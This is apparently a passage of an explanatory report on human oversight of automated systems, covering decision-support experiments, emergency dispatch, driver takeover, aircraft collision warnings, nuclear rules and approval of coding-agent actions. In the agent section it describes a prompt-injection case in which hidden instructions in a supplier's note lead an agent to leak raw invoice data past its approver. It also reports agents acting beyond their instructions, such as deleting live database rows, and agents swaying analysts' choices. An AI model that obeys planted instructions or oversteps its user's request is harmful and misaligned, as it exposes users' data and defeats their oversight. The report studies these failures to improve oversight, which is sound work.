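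That is plausible, but success also requires different things in the two halves of the split. People who outperform the AI on their own only have to benefit from its advice, while people who do worse than the AI have to correct its mistakes without spoiling many of its good decisions. Most reviewers in real-time operations are in the second position, because a company seldom puts a system in charge of decisions that its staff make better, unless the staff are too slow.

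The results varied enormously between experiments, which covered only the tasks researchers happened to choose. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and the average for these was −0.27. The average for open-ended tasks such as writing was +0.19, though this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Courier assignment and train rerouting are closer to choosing from a fixed set of options.

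Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI did better than people alone (+0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Leaving out outlying experiments shrinks this gap to −0.20.

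People and AI together did better in experiments where they handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways, but it is consistent with socio-technical designers' advice to divide the work deliberately. The earlier analysis had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance.

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. How well that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones may matter more than whether people see it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence did this. The better it did, the more often people working with the adviser outperformed both the adviser alone and themselves alone.

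### A trial with emergency dispatchers

Few of these experiments put people under time pressure in their own jobs. An exception is *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), which studied dispatchers at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says, send the right vehicles and talk the caller through resuscitation. A program analysed the calls and updated its estimate of the chance of cardiac arrest every second.

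The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the program detected a possible cardiac arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The dispatcher could ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician. After exclusions, the analysis covered 654 calls in which the patient had actually suffered an arrest.

Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = .15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alert appeared about 20 seconds before they decided on their own. Yet over all calls, the program detected 85.0% of arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%.

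The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, because its results are compatible with anything from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for a 10-point improvement, which was impossible because the dispatchers without alerts already recognised more than 90% of cardiac arrests.

The dispatchers had some reason to distrust the alerts, since fewer than one in five was correct. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the program also gave no explanation of its predictions, so dispatchers had little basis for telling true alerts from false ones. A current system would probably raise fewer false alarms than one from 2018, so dispatchers might take it more seriously.

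Blomberg and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if dispatchers in both groups had acted on every alert. They would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full cardiac arrest response, a 2.7% increase in urgent dispatches. By using their judgement, the dispatchers therefore avoided about 28 needless responses for each arrest they missed. By the gain formula, filtering the alerts was worthwhile only if missing an arrest is less than 28 times as bad as a needless response. Most people would consider it far worse than that, provided that the extra journeys don't leave other patients waiting.

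### Advising, automating and delegating

A designer can automate any given decision, leave it to a person working unaided, or have a person decide with the system's advice. How well the third option combines the strengths of the other two depends on how well people use the advice.

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) argue that the most accurate prediction is often not the best advice. They split the result of giving advice into what would happen if people followed it blindly and what changes because they don't. Good advice accounts for the second part and focuses on cases where people are unsure and likely to follow it.

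In one online experiment, 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. The participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. A chart showed participants that all the engineers were good hires. Using either the job or the personality type perfectly, without the other, would have given the right answer 76% of the time.

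| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best prediction for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best prediction, withheld where participants should know better | 78.8% |
| Best prediction for applicants other than engineers | 81.6% |

The last algorithm ignored the engineers on the assumption that participants would hire them anyway. If participants had followed its advice blindly, they could not have done better than by following the first algorithm's. It worked because they usually overruled it when it was wrong about an engineer and followed its advice more often when they were unsure. The setting was very favourable, because everyone could see exactly what they knew that the algorithm didn't. A real company would first have to find out where its staff go wrong.

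Alex Moehring, an economist who studies how people use AI predictions, similarly suggested in an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could train AI to focus on information people are not already using. For the delivery company, this might mean a program that warns dispatchers about slow kitchens or heavy loads and leaves them to judge the weather.

Moehring had earlier studied radiologists with Agarwal, Rajpurkar and Salz. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight and overlooked its overlap with their own. Unless someone could correct these mistakes, it was best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

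Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, turn this into a method for choosing among the three options. Participants in their study judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true, so an automated decision is correct with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. They measure V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see that probability. A designer should automate the decision where automation's probability of being correct is higher than V(x), and leave it to a person where it is lower.

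When the AI rated a statement equally likely to be true or false (x = 0.5), the 1,501 participants in the first stage were right 62% of the time, against 50% for automation. But when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than if they had accepted the AI's answer. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 0.5. A perfectly rational person who saw the AI's estimate would do at least as well as by following it, so cost would be the only reason to automate. The participants erred mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, whereas the radiologists undervalued the AI's.

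A second stage, with new participants, compared five arrangements. The figure for full automation below is the AI's own accuracy.

| Arrangement | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see a simplified three-level AI estimate | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
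| AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's estimate for the cases they kept added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The AI's advice was valuable when people had to decide every case, as the law or public opinion may require.

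The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which judged 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5%, but their judgements would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

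The 0.4-point gain does not include the cost of people's time. For every 1,000 statements, people would have to judge 139 to add about four correct answers, or about 35 judgements for each extra correct answer. Participants took 47 seconds per statement on average, so each extra correct answer would take nearly half an hour. At the delivery company's wage of $24 an hour, that is about $11, slightly more than the company loses on a bad assignment.

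### Rare disasters

Average error rates can hide rare but disastrous mistakes. The experiments above mostly count all errors equally, and a test with a few dozen or a few hundred items is unlikely to include an event that happens once in 100,000 decisions. A reviewer who seems useless on ordinary errors could still be worth employing to catch a rare, dangerous one, such as the program sending couriers into a flood.

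The gain formula can include such events if the company treats them as a separate kind of error with its own catch rate and loss. Suppose that one assignment in 100,000, or one every ten days, leads to a disaster costing $50,000, which adds an expected loss of $5,000 a day. If the dispatchers catch 60% of these assignments too, they save $3,000 a day, and the $780 loss from checking becomes a gain of $2,220. The company would break even if they caught only 16%. So the objection is sound in principle, and a company that puts only its average loss into the formula may wrongly abolish a useful check.

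The value of the check then depends on whether the reviewer would catch the disaster. Someone who has approved 99,999 assignments without incident may well approve the next one, particularly if the flood doesn't appear on their screen. The company could not easily measure the catch rate from its own records. It would see about 36 such cases a year, and if the dispatchers caught 22, their true catch rate could still be anywhere from roughly 45% to 75%. For a disaster that happens once in ten years, the company would have to plant realistic test cases among the real ones and see how many the dispatchers noticed.

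People can also cause the disasters they are meant to prevent. In Copenhagen, cardiac arrests were only 0.7% of calls, but missing one could be fatal, and dispatchers missed 54 that the program had detected. A human check protects against disasters only if the reviewer's mistakes are mostly harmless, such as sending an ambulance that nobody needs. A designer can encourage this by letting reviewers make decisions more cautious but not less cautious.

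Even where the danger is real, it rarely justifies checking every decision. If the company could use weather warnings to identify the 100 daily assignments that might lead into a flood, checking only those would cost about $20 a day in wages and spoilt assignments. It would prevent as many disasters as checking all 10,000, provided the checkers caught the same share of dangerous assignments.

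## How much time a person needs to act

The gain formula holds only if a reviewer who spots a bad decision can still change it. If the change comes too late, the company pays for the review and still suffers the error.

An intervention takes five steps. The person notices that something is wrong, works out what it is, chooses what to do and does it, and then the action needs time to take effect. The time budget ends at the last moment when an action still helps, so it already allows for the fifth step:

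> time budget = time from the first sign to the harm − time the action needs to take effect

The first four steps have to fit into this budget. If they don't, the right to override exists only on paper.

Suppose a packer at the delivery company sees that an order won't be ready when the courier arrives in eight minutes. The program needs two minutes to find the courier another order and send the new route, which leaves a time budget of six minutes. If the packer has to telephone a dispatcher, it takes three minutes to get through, two to explain the problem, one to choose another order for the courier and one to enter the change. The total is seven minutes, so the dispatcher acts too late, however good their judgement. If the packer can report the delay by pressing a button, it takes only a few seconds.

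*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, requires a nuclear plant's owner to show that staff will finish acting while a safety system can still start in time to make the plant safe. The estimate of how long staff need must be cautious, and should include time for them to finish what they were doing and make sense of a burst of alarms.

### Milliseconds

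Trading programs act within microseconds or milliseconds, and the relays that protect power lines usually detect a short circuit within a few hundredths of a second. Nobody can complete even the first step in that time.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 129 studies of how quickly people take over from an automated car. The shortest of the 520 average times was 0.69 seconds. A trading program that sends an order every millisecond would send 690 orders in that time. People cannot change an order as the program sends it, but they can set limits beforehand or halt the program once they notice losses.

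### Drivers taking over from automation

The studies measured the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 75 metres. Holding a phone or other device added 1.3 seconds, and drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over. In a few studies, drivers responded 1.4 seconds faster when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was purely visual.

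Drivers also take longer to take over when they are given more time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which average takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took about 20 seconds. The averages therefore reflect how much drivers hurry as well as how fast they can act.

In another review that Zhang and colleagues cite, less than 7 seconds was judged too short for a fully distracted driver, and in a third, 10 seconds was considered adequate. Both figures are rightly far above the average takeover time. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers can be much slower than average and that collisions happen among these outliers. They also note that the studies timed the takeover without judging its quality. A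 driver may grab the wheel in two seconds and then steer into the next lane without looking.

Suppose that takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail typical of human response times. If drivers had 7 seconds to respond, more than twice the average, about one in 50 would still not have touched the controls when the time ran out. In a fleet that made 10,000 takeover requests a day, this would happen about 200 times a day. A designer should therefore compare the time budget with the slowest drivers the system must accommodate.

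Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and drivers in a simulator generally expect something to happen. People may well react more slowly after an hour of uneventful motorway driving, when their attention has drifted. Better driving software can warn them earlier, but it doesn't make them react faster.

### Pilots and collision warnings

Most airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals. It first alerts the pilots to traffic. If a collision threatens, it issues an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

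*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses an international standard under which pilots should respond to a first warning within five seconds. If the aircraft is flying level and the warning is to descend, it then takes another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of 1,500 feet per minute, so about eight seconds can pass before the aircraft is moving as intended.

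### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing cargo plane near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet under the same controller in Zurich. The Tupolev's crew had seen the other aircraft on their display and been discussing it for more than a minute and a half when the first alert sounded.

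| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts the crew to traffic | TCAS alerts the crew to traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | Pilot begins to descend; TCAS warning: "climb, climb" | TCAS warning: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 33 | A spare pilot points out the warning; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
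| 30 | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting faster | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 27 | Pilot pushes the nose down again | |
| 22 | | TCAS warning: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew tells the controller that they are descending on a TCAS warning |
| 8 | TCAS warning: "increase climb"; the crew continues to descend | |

The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds from the first warning and needed only about eight to respond and change course. They had enough time, but no clear rule about whether to obey the controller or the machine. BFU found the international and national rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes.

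The danger of a controller contradicting a collision warning was known before the Überlingen collision. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, in which a trainee controller contradicted a TCAS warning and two airliners with 677 people on board missed each other by 35 feet. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002), which was prepared for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, before the Überlingen collision, describes another conflict between a controller and a warning.

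The controller had plenty of time at first, because both aircraft were at the same height and on the same frequency for almost five minutes. But the controller was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice that BFU says management had tolerated for years. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that the main telephone line was out of order and that the controller was trying to reach another airport on the reserve line until about two minutes before the collision. The automatic conflict alert on the ground was also out of service. By AIN's account, the controller should have given an instruction at least 90 seconds before impact, but gave it with only about half that time left.

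After that, the controller had little chance to correct the mistake. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision. The controller's first instruction had taken nearly eight seconds to say. Even if the controller had understood the situation instantly, a new instruction of the same length would have left the Tupolev five seconds at most, and it needed about eight to respond and change course.

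### Giving the machine precedence

According to *TCAS Trouble* (Shieff, 2020), the International Civil Aviation Organization now clearly requires pilots to follow a TCAS warning unless a greater danger, such as high ground or a stall, prevents it. The warning takes precedence over the controller's instructions.

The machine is faster than a controller, who works from radar positions that are a few seconds old and then has to tell the pilots what to do. It also coordinates with the machine in the other aircraft, which is useless if one crew does the opposite of what its warning requires. Pilots also save time because they no longer have to choose between two instructions.

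The pilot is a gate under Baum and Laux's test of what happens if the person does nothing, because the aircraft won't climb until someone moves the controls. But the rule leaves the pilot almost nothing to decide. TCAS gathers and analyses the information and chooses the manoeuvre, and the pilot carries it out.

### How often pilots follow the warnings

Michalski and Drozdowski studied 1,176 first warnings, each lasting at least eight seconds, in a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They scored pilots' responses in two ways.

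| Response after eight seconds | Strict scoring | Scoring that allows for reaction time and acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not separate | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Shieff was probably too harsh in taking the strict figures to mean that a third of aircraft manoeuvred in the wrong direction. Most of the "opposite" responses came from aircraft that were climbing or descending fast when the warning to level off came and hadn't stopped yet. The second method counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed speed in the wrong direction. Michalski and Drozdowski say onboard recordings would be needed to settle which method is better.

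Even on the more generous scoring, pilots fully followed only about a third of the warnings to climb or descend, and more time made little difference. Of 35 pilots who hadn't responded to a climb warning after eight seconds, 20 still hadn't after twelve, and two had started to move the wrong way. For the other 13, the warning had ended by then. If slow reactions were the main reason pilots didn't follow the warnings, more of these pilots should have started to climb.

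Some pilots deliberately ignore warnings. *TCAS RA not followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots by Eurocontrol and the airline association IATA, in which pilots had not followed 15% of warnings, most often because they could see the other aircraft. That can't fully explain the problem, because Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time.

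Disobeying a warning to descend seems to be dangerous. In close encounters where pilots followed the warning, the aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically, compared with 60 feet where pilots climbed instead. But the first average comes from only four encounters and the second from only two.

Manufacturers can also automate the last function. Airbus offers an autopilot function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre correctly. According to a press report, *Risks from in-flight pilot error persist*, Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly it without any action by the pilot, partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly. Pilots of these aircraft can intervene but don't have to.

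### Half an hour in a nuclear plant

British nuclear regulation gives people much more time. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a plant to need no human intervention for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. Western European regulators have a similar rule for reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests allowing at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site.

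The 30-minute figure is a design principle, and ONR says explicitly that it is not based on a systematic analysis of response times. The premise is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and faced with many alarms they don't yet understand. Engineers therefore have to build automatic systems that can cope alone for 30 minutes, for example with enough cooling water. If the operators turn out to need 40 minutes to diagnose the fault and plan a response, the design has to allow for 40.

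During the first half hour, operators may still start a safety system before it starts by itself, or restore one that has failed. But the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly. This is a strict form of letting people make decisions more cautious but not less cautious.

ONR allows exceptions where the fault is obvious and the response simple. A crane driver who is already controlling the load, and only ever has to stop the crane, may be able to respond safely in much less than 30 minutes, because most of the calculated time is for diagnosing the fault and choosing a response, and the driver has almost nothing to diagnose or choose. For older plants that cannot meet the rule, the owner must justify each early action separately and show that staff have clear alarms, simple instructions and regular practice.

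### Slowing the system down

The time a person has to act is not always fixed, because companies often choose speed for convenience. If people are too slow for a system, a designer could slow the system down. For example, a ride-hailing company could change its prices every ten minutes instead of every few seconds, and most riders would hardly notice.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on its cost and on what people do with the time. Suppose the delivery company holds all 10,000 daily assignments for an extra minute. If later deliveries and idle couriers cost $0.05 per assignment, the delay costs $500 a day, and staff would have to correct at least 50 more of the 200 bad assignments to break even. Holding only 100 orders that packers have flagged would cost $5, which a single correction would cover.

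An otherwise harmless delay can lose a company money if its competitors don't wait too. If every trading firm waited a second before each order, investors might lose little, but a firm that waited alone would lose trades to the others, so an exchange or a regulator would have to impose the delay on every firm.

In an emergency, delay itself causes harm. Two aircraft keep closing while the pilots think, and a short circuit keeps heating the line. The nuclear rule suggests a better approach, in which the machine takes the first protective action immediately and is designed to hold the process in a safe condition until people are ready. An automated car that can stop safely by itself gives its driver far more time than one that requires a response within ten seconds. This works only if the machine can reach a safe condition, and an aircraft can't stop in flight to give its pilots more time.

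### Roles that fit the time available

People can set limits beforehand and check results afterwards, however fast the system makes decisions. The table shows what else they can do while a decision can still be changed.

| Time available | Example | Roles a person can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds or less | Trading orders, protection of power lines | None for the current decision; a stopper can prevent later ones |
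| Under a minute, with a response due in about 5 seconds | Aircraft collision warnings | Carrying out the warning; overriding it only if following it would be more dangerous |
| About 10 seconds | Car that asks its driver to take over | Monitor who takes control, if the driver is alert and has free hands |
| Several minutes | Courier assignment, train rerouting | Overrider or handler of referred cases; approver if there are few enough decisions |
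| 30 minutes or more | Nuclear fault after automatic protection has started | Monitor, approver, overrider or handler of referred cases for the later steps, but not for cancelling protection that is working |

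## Approving each action before it is carried out

When a process can wait a few seconds, a company can have a person approve each of the system's actions. The best recent evidence on how well this works comes from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer. Companies also use these agents to manage live computer systems. A single session can include hundreds of permission requests, and the agent waits for an answer to each one, so the approver is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

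### What the approver sees

Most permission prompts show little more than the command the agent wants to run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, users see the most information for the rarest requests, such as approving a whole plan, and the least for everyday commands.

A person may not be able to tell from a command's text what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 user reports the paper analysed, 31 involved prompts that gave too little information to judge.

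*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the approver can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

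Hossain and colleagues tested four displays on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one display and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the display showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
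| The same information, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better may have helped too, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

Reading the fuller displays also takes time. At 33 seconds each, a hundred approvals would take 55 minutes. The agent is idle until the person answers. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports an internal study by the AI company Anthropic in which agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. That figure includes waiting for every kind of reply, so approvals account for only part of it.

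### Why approvers stop looking

People who have clicked "approve" many times without consequence begin to do it by habit. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people before an experiment. Only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of the prompts. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

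Developers call this approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, regard it as a core weakness of approving actions one by one. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often, so they may be shifting some of their attention from approvals to other kinds of oversight.

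Automation bias can affect even people who read the request, because they give a proposal too much weight when it comes from a machine. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports an experiment in which 50 analysts used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an invented advice programme for farms. For each of four choices of method, the researchers randomly told the agent which of two reasonable options to favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, but only 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Following the agent wasn't a mistake here, since both options were reasonable, but an agent with a bad proposal could presumably be persuasive too.

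Bad requests are also harder to catch when they are rare. Psychologists have found this in visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. Stopping sooner can even be a sensible use of an approver's time. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each properly takes 30 seconds, the approver has to read for more than eight hours, on average, to find one.

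Seeing an AI system fail can restore people's attention, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Some mistakes caused the supplied tests to fail, while others were hidden because the tests still passed. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden mistakes, and were highly confident in 79% of the cases they missed. They fixed half of the hidden mistakes that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

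### Anthropic's study of permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) contains the largest comparison between human approval and an automated check. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user, allowing safe ones and blocking the rest. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

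Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.

The testers blocked 143 of these 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change with session length.

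The check blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers did not. It missed 116, and the testers blocked six of those (5%). Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were worse at catching the commands that the check missed than at catching dangerous commands in general, which makes them a poor backup for the check.

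Anthropic also published data from ordinary use of Claude Code. Users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. At some point, 62% of users had reduced the number of requests they received by turning off permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Finally, Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used an AI model to judge how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

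### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify a change to it. The experiment is still the strongest part of the evidence, because the testers and the automated check judged the same commands. Its main weakness is that the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. People protecting their own files would probably check commands more carefully, though the testers knew they were in an evaluation, which should have made them more careful too.

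The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, in which case some of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

The check's 89% may overstate how well it catches everyday mistakes, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

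The 97% approval rate proves little by itself. If 99 in 100 requests are safe, a perfect approver would approve 99% of them.

The flagged sessions are the weakest evidence, since they are not a random sample. Suppose 60 in every 100,000 sessions caused serious harm under both arrangements, and the safety systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged 950 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 2,500 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the share of flagged sessions that caused serious harm would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, even though both were equally safe. Users also choose their own mode, and those doing risky work may prefer manual approval.

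In independent studies, people caught more than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the most basic display blocked 45% of harmful requests.

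The most likely reason for the gap is that bad requests made up 39% of the total in Yan's study and half in Hossain and colleagues' study, and the participants' only task was to judge requests. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session while trying to do other work. The studies differ in many other ways, but most real operations are closer to Anthropic's conditions.

At the delivery company, 2% of assignments are bad, and a dispatcher who spends 15 seconds on each assignment would review 50 in less than 13 minutes. The 60% catch rate in the earlier calculation therefore looks too high. With a catch rate of 13.6% and everything else the same, reviewing every assignment would be worthwhile only if the program got about 14% or more of them wrong.

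### Fewer and larger approvals

Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that people do pay attention to some requests. Plans are usually in ordinary language and arrive before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the goal. Users also see far fewer plans than commands.

But users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different method, and plans probably differ from what users want more often than single commands do. Anthropic did not plant dangerous plans among the ordinary ones, so nobody knows what share of dangerous plans its users would catch.

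In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by comparing four ways of supervising agents that operate websites, with 48 participants. When people supervised through plans, the agents attempted fewer problematic actions, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared. Approving a plan seems to prevent problematic actions more than it helps people notice them later.

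Fewer interruptions can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to place checkpoints in a long task by balancing the time spent checking against the time spent redoing work after a mistake. In a test with 48 people, participants finished 13.5% faster with these checkpoints than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred them. However, the experiment did not compare them with a check at every step, and it did not measure harm.

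Cutting the number of requests may achieve little if the requests stay the same. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group approved 67% of the improper requests it saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel already safe. The comparison is less reliable because the two groups did not see the same requests. Also, 18 requests may be too few to cause much fatigue.

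A larger decision also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade. The analysts who followed Claude Code 86% of the time were making substantial choices about method, like those in a plan.

Approving a plan cannot replace all later checks, because the agent may depart from it. The user in the invoice example would have approved a plan to send the auditor a summary. The system described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which helps scientists run large computing jobs, combines the two levels. Its agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they must ask before submitting a job or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter the agents' own permissions.

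Some developers already work this way. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that planning with the agent was one of four main ways they kept control. A dispatcher at the delivery company could similarly approve the evening's staffing plan, or a proposal to stop bicycle deliveries during a storm, and leave individual assignments to the program.

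### Added effort and second approvers

Designers can also make it harder for people to approve actions without thinking. AI Village, a community of AI security researchers, describes a pilot in high-school computer science classes in which people must predict what an action will do before they approve it. The pilot compares this with a simple confirmation. It counts how much planted misbehaviour people catch and how many harmless requests they flag. The second count matters because people who expect a trick may start refusing harmless requests.

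In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took twice as long with the fullest display as with the barest and approved less than half as many harmful requests, but they also refused 14% of harmless ones instead of 8%. A display that makes checking easier may not have the same benefit. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

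Two-person approval, which banks use for large payments, does not seem to have been tested in a comparable way with AI agents. If two approvers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 25%. They would probably catch fewer, because both would see the same uninformative prompt and each might rely on the other to read it. A second approver with different information would help more. At the delivery company, for example, a packer who knows an order's weight would be more useful than another dispatcher looking at the same map.

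### Approvals that rarely change anything

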